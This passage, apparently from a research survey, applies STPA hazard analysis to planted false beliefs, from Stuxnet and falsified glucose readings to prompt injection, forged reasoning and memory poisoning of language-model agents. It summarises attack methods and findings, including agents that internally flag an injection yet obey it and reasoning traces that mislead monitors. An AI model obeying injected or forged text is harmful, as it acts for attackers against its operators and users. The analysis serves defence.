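The plant's network had no outside connection, so someone probably carried Stuxnet in on a USB drive or a maintenance laptop. Stuxnet spread to the small industrial computers that set the speed of the centrifuges. It then ran the centrifuges at their highest speed and then their lowest, whatever speed the operators had requested, while sending false readings to the control room.

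Nourian and Madnick drew the plant as a hierarchy of control loops. At the top, an operator sends commands through a screen to the supervisory system, known as SCADA, and receives results from it. One level down, SCADA is itself a controller, with three lower controllers beneath it that handle centrifuge speed, enrichment and the centrifuge sensors. The analysis identified sixteen loops, five of which contributed directly to the threats. It lists these threats for the system as a whole:

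| Threat | In the Stuxnet attack |
|---|---|
| T1: Controllers receive false results | Operators did not recognize the damage to the centrifuges |
| T2: The system carries out the attacker's operations | The centrifuges ran at speeds that nobody had requested |
| T3: Malicious operations stay hidden from the controllers | SCADA's picture of the process did not include them |
| T4: The whole system is blind to what the centrifuges are doing | No control verified the results or authenticated the reports |
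| T5: Results arrive late | Stuxnet did not use this, but was in a position to |

False results, hidden operations and a blind system largely describe one condition, in which the controllers' process model no longer matched the centrifuges. Operators believed the machines were running as requested. Malicious speed commands did the physical damage, and false feedback kept people from stopping it. The operators never gave those commands, so an analyst who looked only for a false belief behind them would miss half of the attack.

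Nourian and Madnick blame the design for failing to verify feedback. Nothing at the lower levels checked whether results were correct, components did not have to prove their identity, and the sensors had no secure channel to the controllers. The paper proposes cryptographic checks on where results come from, and a separate controller that simulates each requested operation and compares the simulated results with the reported ones.

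Neither measure would be enough alone. Comparing reports with the requested operation will not catch a false report that looks like a normal run, which is what an attacker would want to send. In the plant Nourian and Madnick describe, the operator already has an automatic check of this kind. Cryptography stops an attacker from altering results in transit, but an infected component could send false results with a valid signature. To address this, the paper also requires the plant to verify the software inside each component.

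The analysis also describes the controllers' process model as "incomplete" because nobody had specified how results should pass up the hierarchy. False results could therefore reach a high-level controller before a lower one had verified them. This design gap existed before the attack, whereas the belief that the centrifuges were running normally was false only because of Stuxnet.

Nourian and Madnick conclude that their method finds threats that component-by-component methods miss. But they knew what Stuxnet had done before they began, so their study is weak evidence that the plant's designers would have foreseen the attack with the same method.

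No controller in the plant had learned its behaviour from data. People operated the top level, and the machines below followed rules that engineers had written. False feedback from an attacker is therefore an older problem than neural networks. Researchers who attack a learned controller through its sensors have to show what, if anything, the learning adds to the problem.

### False readings for a glucose predictor

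Insulin delivery increasingly depends on wireless links and automatic control. *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025), a review of the field, warns that this exposes patients to life-threatening treatment errors. In *Systematically Assessing the Security Risks of AI/ML-enabled Connected Healthcare Systems*, Elnawawy, Hallajiyan and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment on such a system. The system resembles the forecasting version of the running example, with a phone that passes the sensor's readings to a network in the cloud.

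The makers of commercial systems keep their networks confidential, so the researchers used a published one. It was a recurrent network, which processes readings in sequence and carries information from one to the next. The data came from six people with type 1 diabetes over eight weeks, with about 10,000 training samples and 2,500 test samples for each person. It included sensor readings, finger-prick measurements, insulin doses, meals, heart rate and sleep. The researchers attacked a personal model for each patient and one model trained on all six.

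The study's imagined attacker breaks into the Bluetooth link between sensor and phone. The attacker can read the meal and insulin records on the phone but can alter only the sensor readings. A program called URET then searches for altered readings that raise the forecast. The researchers kept the altered values between 125 and 499 milligrams per decilitre for a fasting patient and between 180 and 499 after a meal. The study counts glucose above these lower limits as high, and 499 is the highest value in the data.

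Before the attack, the typical forecasting error was 18.3 milligrams per decilitre on average across the seven models and about 21 for the worst. The attack increased the error for every model, and the increase was larger with the after-meal limit. The study also counted how often the attack made the system diagnose high glucose in a patient whose glucose was really normal or low:

| True state and patient | Fasting | After a meal |
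|---|---|---|
| Normal, most resistant patient | 67.4% | 44.2% |
| Normal, most vulnerable patient | 100% | 97.9% |
| Low, most resistant patient | 72.4% | 28.0% |
| Low, most vulnerable patient | 100% | 100% |

Elnawawy and colleagues attribute the higher fasting rates to the smaller change the attacker has to make. The forecast also needs to rise less to count as high, because the fasting threshold is 125 instead of 180.

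The results show that controlling one channel is often enough to produce a dangerous forecast. They come from recorded data, and no pump delivered insulin. They therefore don't show what would have happened to a patient as false forecasts led to doses and those doses changed later readings.

### Whether the network misread the data

The study calls its method an evasion attack, which it defines by slight changes to the input, but raising a reading from 65 to at least 180 is a large change. Every altered reading was at or above the study's limit for high glucose, so a sound forecaster would often have predicted high glucose too. On the competent-reader test, most of these cases look like false feedback. But URET searched for readings that raised the forecast, and it may have found some that the network handled badly. The experiment did not compare the altered readings with genuine high readings,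 so it can't distinguish between the two explanations.

We can split the error to see what a comparison would have to measure. Let y′ be the falsified record, f the network, g the glucose level that actually follows, and r(y′) the forecast that a competent reader would make from the same falsified record. Then

f(y′) − g = [f(y′) − r(y′)] + [r(y′) − g].

The first bracket is the error from the network's misreading of the data, and the second is the error that the false data would cause even for a competent reader. Suppose the patient's glucose will be 70, the network forecasts 210, and a competent reader forecasts 195. Of the total error of 140, the false data account for 125 and the network for 15. An error of 15 is within this network's ordinary range, so we would say that it interpreted the false data competently. If the competent reader had forecast 100, most of the error would come from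 the network.

An experiment could estimate this by giving the network three kinds of record:

- genuine records from times when the patient's glucose was high;
- records from normal or low periods into which the researchers have pasted a genuine high stretch from another day;
- records that a search program has altered to raise the forecast.

The researchers would match the genuine, pasted and searched records for glucose level and recent trend. If all three kinds led to similar forecasts, the search would have added nothing, and the network would be treating false highs as it treats real ones. If the searched records led to much higher forecasts than the genuine ones, the search would have found a weakness in the network. The pasted records test whether the network detects that the glucose readings don't fit the meals and insulin doses around them, as a careful clinician sometimes would.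 For the direct version of the insulin controller, the same experiment would compare doses instead of forecasts.

Data on genuine highs would also help to explain why some patients resisted the attack. For the most resistant patient with normal glucose, the falsified readings after a meal were at least 180, yet fewer than half of the forecasts were high. The network may have used the insulin record to predict a fall, or it may have pulled every forecast towards that patient's usual level. *Learning from the Good Ones* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that extended the attack to twelve patients, gives some support to the second explanation. It found that the less vulnerable patients tended to have a larger share of normal readings in their ordinary data. A network that resists false highs for this reason might also miss real ones, so its resistance should not be counted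 as a defence.

*GlucOS* (2024), a design for a secure insulin system that lets people load their own learned models, considers an attack without any false readings. The sensor and pump work correctly, but an attacker, perhaps in a restaurant, serves the patient food with an amount of carbohydrate calculated to produce readings that mislead the predictor. Because the readings are accurate, the second bracket contains only the uncertainty that any forecaster would face, and any error much larger than that would have to come from the network.

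### Automating the search for attack paths

Elnawawy and colleagues examined one attack route in detail. Others exist because patients and hospitals connect medical devices to phones, cameras and meters from many manufacturers, and each of these products has its own weaknesses. SAMD, a tool by Hallajiyan and colleagues, applies STPA-Sec to medical devices to search for these routes automatically.

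An analyst gives SAMD the device's control structure, a description of what it does, the type of machine learning it uses and a known attack on that type. The tool identifies the technologies named in the device's documents, such as Wi-Fi or an operating system. For each one, it retrieves up to ten of the most recent entries in a public database of software vulnerabilities. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, classifies each vulnerability by whether it could let an attacker alter the data reaching the device's model. For the relevant ones, it writes a five-stage scenario, from reconnaissance and gaining access to the effect on the patient.

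Hallajiyan and colleagues tried SAMD on five devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration. One recommends insulin doses. The other four measure bone density from scans, detect diabetic eye disease, grade embryos, and monitor pulse and breathing by video. SAMD retrieved 165 vulnerabilities and selected 57, of which the researchers confirmed 36 by hand. They checked a random 22 of the 108 it rejected and found none that it should have kept, though with a sample this small, SAMD could still have wrongly rejected about a dozen.

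The limit of ten recent entries may matter more, because an old vulnerability can remain on a medical device long after ten newer entries have displaced it from SAMD's search. Of the 36 confirmed vulnerabilities, 35 dated from 2025. Elnawawy and colleagues had noted in 2024 that medical devices typically don't receive routine security updates, and one eye camera in their survey came with a computer running Windows 7.

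Two other language models, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, judged the 36 scenarios. A scenario counted as correct only if both judges accepted every step. The reported accuracy of 95.3% is the average of the five devices' scores, so the embryo system's one scenario has as much weight as the eye system's 17 combined. Counting each scenario equally, the judges accepted about 32 of the 36, or 89%.

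The judges assessed whether each step was relevant to false data and consistent with the device's description and the vulnerability. Nobody carried out the attacks, so the score measures plausibility to a language model. Models trained on similar text may also share mistakes. The insulin device gives some reason for concern, because both judges accepted all four of its scenarios even though the tool that supplied its machine-learning attack chose model inversion, which is normally used to extract private information from a model, not to make it recommend a wrong dose. Hallajiyan and colleagues recommend a final human review. They also had people assess five scenarios, one per device, when choosing which model should write the scenarios.

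SAMD is most useful for tracing how an attack reaches the model. In its published example for the eye-disease system, an attacker gets into the local network, exploits a flaw in a program for viewing medical images, and changes the exposure of the retinal pictures. A manufacturer can use this to decide which program to avoid or which link to protect. The scenario then says that the model grades the disease wrongly and describes the effect on the patient. It doesn't specify what the model would infer about the eye, or whether an ophthalmologist would make the same mistake with the same pictures. The group's earlier paper, *Systems-Theoretic and Data-Driven Security Analysis in ML-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), explicitly excludes failures in the machine-learning life cycle.

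An STPA analyst would need that missing part to decide whether protecting the image files is enough. If only the network would misjudge the picture, the manufacturer should also ask why exposure affects the grade, because a badly adjusted camera could cause the same error by accident.

### What a learned estimator changes

The grid's estimator has an equation for what the readings should be if its estimate is correct. A glucose forecaster has no such equation, so a forecast of 220 doesn't show how well the inputs agreed with one another. Engineers could add some checks. The data in the 2024 experiment included occasional finger-prick measurements that the attacker could not alter, so a fixed rule could have raised an alarm when a finger-prick gave 65 and the sensor gave 180. The network received both kinds of measurement, but whether it learned to compare them is unknown.

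A separate anomaly detector can partly replace the missing residual. It learns what ordinary readings look like and screens new ones before they reach the network. *ROAST* (Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) found that such detectors tend to miss false highs in patients whose glucose is often high. One patient's readings exceeded 130 even without an attack, and a detector trained on all twelve patients accepted many falsified values as normal for that person. Training on the less vulnerable patients, with some attacked examples added, raised the share of attacks caught by an average of 16.2% when the attacker had limited knowledge of the network.

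In the *ROAST* experiments, the attacker didn't know about the detector. Liu and colleagues assumed a much better informed attacker, who designs the false readings to evade the check. Testing a detector against an unaware attacker doesn't show how well it would perform against an informed one.

Learned estimators are also entering the grid. *Learning Without Adversarial Training* (2026) describes networks that map meter readings to the state in a single pass, instead of solving the estimation problem afresh for each set of readings. Engineers can still calculate a residual because the physics that links state to readings is known. But the network's estimate need not be the best fit, so accurate meters may produce larger residuals, and the usual calculation of the threshold no longer applies. The change could occasionally help the defender, because if the attacker adds Hc to the readings and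 the network's estimate does not move at all, the residual also changes by Hc and the attack becomes visible. The attack stays hidden if the network's estimate shifts with the false readings as the old estimator's did.

An explicit estimator also shows how much each meter matters. In the three-meter example, the estimate of x₂ is

x̂₂ = (2z₂ + z₃ − z₁) / 3.

Adding 5 to the second reading therefore raises x̂₂ by 10/3, whatever the other readings are. An analyst can see from the formula which meters most need protection. A network's sensitivity to a channel, by contrast, varies with the rest of its input, so the same false reading might barely change a glucose forecast at night but change it a great deal just after a meal. Testers can measure this sensitivity in many situations, but an attacker may choose one they didn't test.

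The grid's formula is based on its wiring, so it remains true during an attack. A network relies on whatever correlations helped it in training, and some of them may not reflect cause and effect. For example, people tend to take insulin when their glucose is high, so a forecasting model could learn to associate a recent dose with high glucose. An attacker who couldn't alter the glucose readings might then raise the forecast by adding a false dose to the record, although a clinician would expect that dose to lower glucose. An analyst who used medical knowledge to decide what to protect would have guarded the record against deleted doses but overlooked added ones.

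## Manipulated context in language-model agents

A language-model agent gets most of its information about its surroundings as text. It works in a loop: the model writes a request to a tool, such as a calendar program, software adds the tool's reply to the text so far, and the model reads everything again before choosing its next step. If a diabetes clinic used such an agent to book appointments and order glucose sensors, the text might contain the clinic's standing instructions, a nurse's request, this week's calendar, an email from a supplier and notes that the agent saved last month.

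### One input for commands and feedback

An STPA analyst would draw separate arrows for the texts the agent reads. The standing instructions and the nurse's request are commands from controllers above the agent. The calendar and the email are feedback, and the saved notes hold part of the agent's process model. But the agent receives all of them through a single input, its context, whereas a thermostat has a separate dial and thermometer.

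Software labels the parts of an agent's context with markers that show whether text comes from the operator, the user, a tool or the model itself. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* that these roles should also determine authority. The operator's instructions take priority over the user's, and the agent should treat text from a tool as information, never as instructions. But the markers are part of the text, and models do not reliably follow them. In indirect prompt injection, attackers exploit this by placing an instruction in a web page, an email or other data that the agent will read.

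### Four false beliefs

Altered text can give an agent false beliefs of at least four kinds. At the clinic they might look like this:

| The false belief is about | What the text contains | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| The world | A stock list that someone has changed from 2 boxes of sensors to 20 | Orders no sensors |
| Who is speaking | A supplier's leaflet with a request for capital letters, worded like a nurse's message | Writes its summary in capitals |
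| What it has been asked to do | A saved plan that someone has changed from "book a check-up" to "book an eye test" | Books the wrong appointment |
| What it did earlier | A false note that it sent a reminder yesterday | Sends no reminder |

The false stock figure is false feedback, like a falsified glucose reading, because it would mislead a clerk too.

A belief about who is speaking concerns the control structure itself. It still belongs to the process model, although a thermostat never needs one.

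It is less clear whether the altered plan corrupts the agent's process model. Thomas's model of a controller lists its responsibilities separately from its process model, so the attack could be described as changing the agent's job but not its beliefs. But an agent has to infer its task from text, just as it infers the stock level, and it can get either wrong. *Context manipulation attacks* (2025) reports that corrupting the stored plans of web-browsing agents led them to take unauthorized actions. The attack worked even on a system that gives its component agents separate contexts, if the added steps logically connected the user's task to the attacker's aim.

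A false record of past actions can also corrupt a controller's estimate of the current state. The insulin controller needs its dose record to estimate how much insulin is still active, so deleting the latest entry could lead it to deliver another dose.

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (2025) sorts attacks by where the text enters: the user's prompt, external data or stored memory. This helps engineers decide which channel to protect, but the channel doesn't determine which of the agent's beliefs an attack corrupts. For example, a false memory entry could concern the stock, the nurse's request or yesterday's reminder.

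### Unauthorized command or false belief

Suppose the agent reads the leaflet and follows an instruction in it to write the summary in capitals. On one interpretation, the leaflet's author has given a command without the authority to do so, and the agent has obeyed. The agent may correctly represent the instruction as part of the leaflet, but its rule about whom to obey is faulty. STPA would classify this as an unsafe command from another controller. On the other interpretation, the agent's rule of obeying the nurse is sound, but it falsely believes the instruction came from the nurse.

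Let q be the probability that the agent takes the sentence to be the nurse's, a its chance of complying if it does, and b its chance of complying if it knows that the sentence comes from the leaflet. The overall rate of compliance is

qa + (1 − q)b.

Counting successful attacks can't establish whether they work by giving the agent a false belief. A success rate of 30% would result if attacks produced a false belief in a third of trials, succeeded in 90% of those, and never succeeded in the rest. It would also result if attacks never produced a false belief but still succeeded in 30% of trials.

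If the attack works by giving the agent a false belief about who is speaking, compliance should vary with how the network represents the speaker, and labeling the true source more clearly should protect the agent. If the agent is instead obeying an unauthorized command, the network may represent the source correctly even when the attack succeeds. A clearer label would then help little, and engineers would have to change how the agent uses the label.

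### Detecting an extra task

In *Get my drift?* (2024), Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues looked for traces of injected tasks in the activations of six language models. They built over 500,000 examples, each pairing a user's task with a passage of text, and inserted a second task into some of the passages. They recorded the activations at the last position in the text, first after the user's task alone and then after the task and passage together, and trained a linear probe on the difference. The best linear probe for each model had an AUC above 0.99, even though the test used kinds of attack that were not in its training data. AUC is the chance that a random example with an injected task scores higher than a random clean one, and guessing gives 0.5.

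The probe detects more than a change of topic. In one test on the smallest model, both sets of passages contained the same questions, written as requests in one set and worked into ordinary prose in the other. Probes on early layers scored about 0.6, and those on later layers about 0.99.

These networks evidently detect an extra request, which is consistent with both readings of the dispute. In a related measure, the signal was about equally strong whether the model carried out the injected task or ignored it. The signal also doesn't show who the network identified as the source of the request.

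### Probing for the speaker

Ye and colleagues trained probes to identify a passage's role from a model's activations. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers of five roles: operator, user, tool, the model's private reasoning and its public reply. Because the passages were the same, the probes could learn only how the markers affected the activations. The team then tested text whose style and markers disagreed. In four models, messages written by real users still scored between 76% and 88% as user text when marked as tool output, and never above 20% as tool text.

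The misperception also predicted behaviour. Ye and colleagues gave an agent web pages to summarize that contained a hidden request to send out a file. They kept the request fixed but surrounded it with 212 different framings, some of which attributed the text to the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent complied 2% of the time when the request scored lowest as user text and 70% of the time when it scored highest. If q was near zero for the lowest scores, b is at most about 0.02, as the false-belief reading predicts. Compliance also rose with the score among framings that declared the same role.

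It is less certain what the probe detects. A user marker indicates both that a person is speaking and that the model should act on the words. A probe trained on markers can't separate the two, so a high score might mean that the model attributes the text to the nurse, or only that it treats the text as something to obey. The second is compatible with an unauthorized command. Ye and colleagues varied the wording around the request. A more direct test would keep the wording fixed, edit the activations to represent a different speaker, and check whether the agent still complied.

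### Recognizing an injection and obeying it

Other experiments suggest that agents obey instructions that their activations mark as injected. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) labelled each step of an agent's work by whether the latest tool result contained an injected instruction, regardless of what the agent did next. They tested eight open-weight models, the largest of which was Kimi-K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Linear probes applied to the activations before the model wrote anything scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on tasks, attacks and agent instructions absent from their training data.

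Yet on a difficult set of tasks, attacks against one of these models, Qwen3-8B, succeeded 47.2% of the time. Dong and colleagues call this a knowledge–action gap. To close it, they started the model's reasoning with a short warning about injected instructions whenever the probe's score passed a threshold. Attack success fell to 2.9% on Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to zero on the larger Qwen3.5-27B. Performance on ordinary tasks changed by less than four percentage points on either model.

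This failure looks like an inadequate control algorithm, since the network contained the information and the agent wasn't acting on it. But the warning could also have worked by correcting a false belief about the source. And if the agent's actions did not depend on the signal, the signal fails use, one of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards for a belief.

Dong and colleagues also had the models choose between paired statements at the start of their reasoning. Qwen3-8B's answers matched the probe best when the statement to accept was that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. A model that accepts this statement has correctly identified the directive's source, although the statement's mention of a tool output may have prompted the answer.

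### When both speakers are genuine

Operators and users sometimes give conflicting instructions through their proper channels. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, tested eight models on 41 pairs of incompatible demands, such as replying in a data format and replying in plain prose. The models followed the operator in 10% to 96% of conflicts.

Llama-3.1-8B had the lowest figure. In the control, both demands arrived in the user's message. Llama followed the operator's demand 29 percentage points less often when it came through the operator's channel than it followed the corresponding demand in the control. A model that ignored the channel should have shown little difference, so Llama seems to distinguish between the channels but give priority to the wrong one.

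A probe on Llama's activations predicted whether the model would follow the operator or the user with 97% accuracy, compared with 80% when using only the type and style of the prompt. Changing the activations along the average of four probes' directions raised compliance with the operator from 13% to 53% on a subset of four conflicts. The direction that best separated the outcomes raised it to only 16%, so an accurate probe may not identify what drives the choice. Because the signal predicts whom the model will follow rather than who is speaking, it is part of decision making and not of the process model. Zeng (2025), in *Who is In Charge?*, likewise found that models detect conflicts between operator and user internally but do not resolve them consistently.

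These conflicts were mostly about format and style. Whether models handle hostile instructions in the same way is an open question.

### Comparing the signals on the same attacks

Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted several of these methods to the same prompts. The two researchers, who work at the security company Operant AI, tested two models with 2,000 attacks each and measured how well each method separated successful and failed attacks from 1,000 harmless prompts. These are the AUC scores for four of the five methods:

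| What the method measures | Qwen3.6, successful | Qwen3.6, failed | Gemma 4, successful | Gemma 4, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence of an injection | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Resemblance to the operator's text | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Exposure, from Dong and colleagues | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Attention drawn from the user's task | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

The presence signal is clearest when the attack fails, which suggests that recognizing an injection usually goes with resisting it. Successful attacks look more like the operator's own text, as the false-belief reading predicts. However, the exposure probe, which is also trained to detect injections, responds more strongly to successful attacks, as we would expect if the model recognizes the injection and obeys it.

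The researchers replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions that claimed more authority, and this added wording could by itself make the text resemble an operator's. But the wording appears in only 53 of the 800 successful attacks on Qwen, compared with 234 of 569 on Gemma, and the resemblance gap is larger on Qwen. The added wording is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

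A network could represent the leaflet's sentence both as an injected instruction and as the nurse's request. It would then fail the standard of coherence, and there might be no fact about which it "really" believed. The loss scenario depends on which representation drives the action. For injected instructions, the better evidence so far points to confusion about the source, because rewording the frame around a fixed request in the role experiments changed both the perceived speaker and the behaviour. For conflicts between operator and user, a faulty priority rule explains more. Neither result excludes the other cause, so an analyst should write both scenarios. Clearer marking of sources addresses the confusion, and training in whom to obey addresses the faulty rule. A check outside the model that blocks the harmful action covers both.

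### Memories that outlast the input

An injected instruction normally loses its effect once the text containing it leaves the agent's input, but memory can prolong that effect. Because a model can read only a limited amount of text at once, many agents use a separate memory system that saves material from each session and retrieves whatever seems relevant at the start of later ones. *From Thinker to Society* (2026) describes poisoning this memory as turning outside inputs into "internal false beliefs".

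Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, measured how long the effect lasts. Their agent, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, worked through series of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, each in a fresh session. One tool result in the first session contained an injected instruction, and the attacker did nothing more. The table gives results for five memory systems, with instructions that a second model had refined for each system:

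| Memory system | Runs in which the agent complied in the first session | Runs in which it complied in a later session | Share of all later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 19% | 71% | 44% |
| Graphiti | 4% | 30% | 9% |
| Letta | 26% | 51% | 46% |
| Mem0 | 10% | 40% | 21% |
| Memora | 25% | 67% | 30% |

In at least 52% of runs with A-MEM (71 minus 19), the agent must have failed to comply at first and complied later. In some of these runs, the agent may have had no occasion to comply during the first task. But memory can also remove the evidence that an instruction came from a stranger. Yang and colleagues give the example of an email that misstates how the user wants invoices handled. The memory system may save this as the user's preference, and the agent then applies it to every later invoice.

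Saving the email in this way changes how an STPA analyst would classify the error. In the first session, a competent reader would see that the claim came from an email, so an agent that believed it would have misread its feedback. In a later session, the same reader would see only a note about the user's preference and would be misled too, so the feedback is now false. An analyst can at least find and read the note. It resembles the touchdown signal that Mars Polar Lander's software kept after the legs had stopped shaking, but it can also lead to new entries. When the agent acts on the note, the memory system may save an account of that action, which later looks like a precedent. With Letta, more than half of the retrievals that contained the instruction included such an account.

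The effect varied with what else was in memory. In longer series that mixed the four kinds of task, Letta's agent still complied on about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions after the attack, while the other systems' rates declined. When the researchers first filled the memory with about 50 harmless conversations, Letta's rate fell to zero and no system exceeded 5.3%, but the agent using Memora still complied at least once in 45% of those runs.

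Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, found that defences against prompt injection fail to cover memory poisoning, and that agents which save and retrieve memories more readily are easier to exploit. Repair is a separate problem, because someone has to remove the false entry and any entries derived from it without erasing true ones. *MemSecBench* (2026) tests whether false content enters memory, whether the agent acts on it, and whether it can be selectively removed. Every combination of agent software and language model tested was vulnerable.

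### STPA analyses of tool-using agents

Researchers have applied STPA to language-model agents since 2025, but they have said little about what the agent believes. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) considers an agent that runs experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. In its demonstration, the human team has the flawed process model. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) focuses on the hazard that a model's abilities exceed what its safeguards were set for, which also concerns what others know about the agent.

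Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, analyze a calendar agent much like the clinic's. In their example, a user enters a medical appointment that clashes with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and reveals the reason to the user's colleagues, without any attacker. The researchers use losses like this to derive rules about which data may reach which tool, and propose that software outside the agent enforce them. They then searched a formal model of the system for violations, and quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them.

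Such rules stop the email regardless of what the agent believes, whether it misjudged what was private, misunderstood its task or obeyed a stranger. But they depend on labels that mark each piece of data as private or public, and its source as trusted or not. These labels are the process model of the software that enforces the rules, so a false label could let the leak through. Doshi and colleagues suggest that companies use only trusted suppliers' tools or require certified labels.

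*Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems* (Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham, 2026) describes a war game that tried out STPA-Sec on a language-model agent that helps one person supervise a swarm of surveillance drones. One team used STPA-Sec to anticipate attacks, and another used a modified form of it to design them. The attackers proposed 21 attacks, and the defenders had anticipated ten of them. Ten of the 21 were judged at least partly successful.

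The listed attacks include prompt injection through the physical surroundings and false alarms that poison the agent's memory. The control diagram shows what the agent sends and receives but includes no process model for it, so it omits the step that would explain how the false alarms lead to a loss. Presumably the agent comes to believe that alerts of a certain kind are false, and then ignores a real one. An analyst who wrote down that belief would see that protecting the drones' sensors isn't enough, because the sensors might report each decoy accurately.

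### Written reasoning as evidence of belief

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. Unlike the direct insulin controller, they produce statements such as "there are 20 boxes in stock" between the inputs and the action. Such a statement is an explicit belief, in the sense used earlier, only if the rest of the controller acts on it.

An agent's written reasoning is often a poor guide to whether it will resist an injected instruction. Dong and colleagues examined 634 steps at which Qwen3-8B had received an injected instruction and their probe had detected it. Gupta and Tembey report that in 47.0% of these steps the model wrote that there was a risk but took no defensive action, which would have falsely reassured someone monitoring the reasoning. In another 30.9% the reasoning did not discuss the risk, so the monitor would have had no warning. The reasoning was a much better guide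 when it went on to plan an effective defence, and the attack failed in 92.9% of those cases.

Gupta and Tembey also cite one case from Anthropic's research in which Claude Opus 4.5 internally registered suspicious search results as a prompt injection but did not mention this in its output. *Memory as an Attack Surface in LLM Agents* (2026) cautions that reasoning traces can be unreliable explanations of why an agent follows a corrupted memory.

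Written reasoning still influences what agents do, as the inserted warnings showed, and attackers can exploit this. Ye and colleagues added forged reasoning, in the style of the model's own, to harmful requests and sent them to six OpenAI models from 2025. The models complied with at most 4% of such requests without the forgery and about 60% on average with it. Absurd justifications worked almost as well as plausible ones. When the researchers kept the argument but removed the characteristic style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

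The models therefore seem to act on any text that appears as their own reasoning, and an attacker can write some of that text. An analyst who finds a false statement there has to check who wrote it and whether it affected the agent's actions. One way to test its effect is to correct it, for example by changing 20 boxes to 2, and let the agent continue. If the agent then orders sensors, the false statement had kept it from ordering them. Otherwise, something else was the cause.

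Ye and colleagues argue that a model that can't tell forged reasoning from its own has to treat both with suspicion. Defending against forgeries may therefore make the model sometimes disregard its own conclusions, which would make its written reasoning a poorer guide to what it does.

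## How planted false beliefs differ from accidental ones

A clerk who types 20 boxes of sensors instead of 2 misleads the clinic's agent as much as an attacker who changes the figure. The insulin controller gives the same two units at a glucose level of 65 whether someone forged the reading or the sensor drifted. Researchers disagree about how much this difference in cause should matter to an STPA analyst.

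### Whether the attacker's intent matters

Young and Leveson hold that safety and security can share one analysis. The argument has four premises:

- Both fields exist to prevent losses, and a loss is the same loss whatever caused it.
- A controller acts on its process model, so a given false belief leads to the same command however it arose. A crew that takes a friendly aircraft for an enemy will fire on it, whether the identification signal was lost by accident or someone faked it.
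- Defenders control the design of their own system. They do not control attackers, usually know little about them, and may never learn whether a past loss was deliberate.
- A design that keeps the system out of a vulnerable state protects it against everything that could have exploited that state, including threats nobody has thought of.

Analysts should therefore begin with losses and design, and consider attackers only when they write loss scenarios. Critics think analysts have to do too much in this single step, with too little help.

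In *Exploring the Modeling of Attack Strategies for STPA*, Altawairqi and Maarek (2019) argue that a deliberate scenario depends on the attacker's goals, the attacker's capabilities, and the system's attack surface, meaning the places where an attacker can get in. STPA's control diagram shows none of these because STPA describes a system from the system's perspective. STPA guides analysts towards accidental ways a control loop can fail but gives no guidance on deliberate ones. They argue that STPA-Sec has the same gap because it does not treat deliberate scenarios separately. Analysts therefore need a model of the attacker as well as a model of the system.

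Altawairqi and Maarek use the example of an attack on a German steel mill, reported in 2014. The attackers reportedly entered the plant's network through a phishing email, moved on to the production network and disabled the safety settings of a blast furnace, which the operators then could not stop. An STPA of the furnace finds that the computer must not shut off the cooling water while hot air is flowing, but it doesn't lead the analyst to the phishing email. To make that connection, Altawairqi and Maarek propose a tree with the attacker's goal at the root. The analyst splits the goal into narrower intentions, each intention into ways of tampering with a part of the control loop, and each of those into weaknesses in particular components. The analyst then uses a profile of the attacker's skills and motives to decide which branches to examine first.

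*A rigorous tool-supported methodology for assuring the security and safety* (Howard, 2019), which covers systems that combine computers with physical machinery, adds a step for modelling adversaries. Its list of adversaries for a group of drones includes nation states, activists, curious individuals and "unintentional adversaries", a category that blurs the distinction between attack and accident.

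Both sides can use the same losses and unsafe control actions, and the steel mill analysis takes these from ordinary STPA. They disagree about how to find the causes, how likely each cause is and how long a fix will last. Intent matters to those questions because an attacker picks a false belief for the harm it will do, whereas how often a sensor drifts does not depend on the resulting harm.

### Inputs chosen because they work

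Suppose the insulin controller dangerously misreads one record in a million. A sensor that reports every five minutes produces about 105,000 records a year, so a patient would experience this error about once every ten years. An attacker who finds one of the bad records and can feed it to the controller causes the error on the first attempt.

In symbols, let p(y) be how often the record y occurs in ordinary use and h(y) the harm that follows from it. Accidents cost, on average,

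Σ p(y) h(y),

while an attacker can cause the largest h(y) among all the records within reach. Engineers who collect more data and retrain may halve the average and leave the maximum where it was.

*Spoofing the Latent State* (Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measured this difference on LeWorldModel, a network that plans from pictures. In the main task, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block to the position shown in a goal picture. The network turns the camera picture and the goal picture into lists of 192 numbers each, predicts the lists that various actions would lead to, and picks the actions whose predicted list is closest to the goal's. The attackers drew a scene with the block in a false position, then searched for a slight change to the real picture that would give almost the same list as the false scene. Changing each pixel by at most 4 levels out of 255 cut the planner's success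 rate from 87% to 32%, while random changes twice as large had almost no effect.

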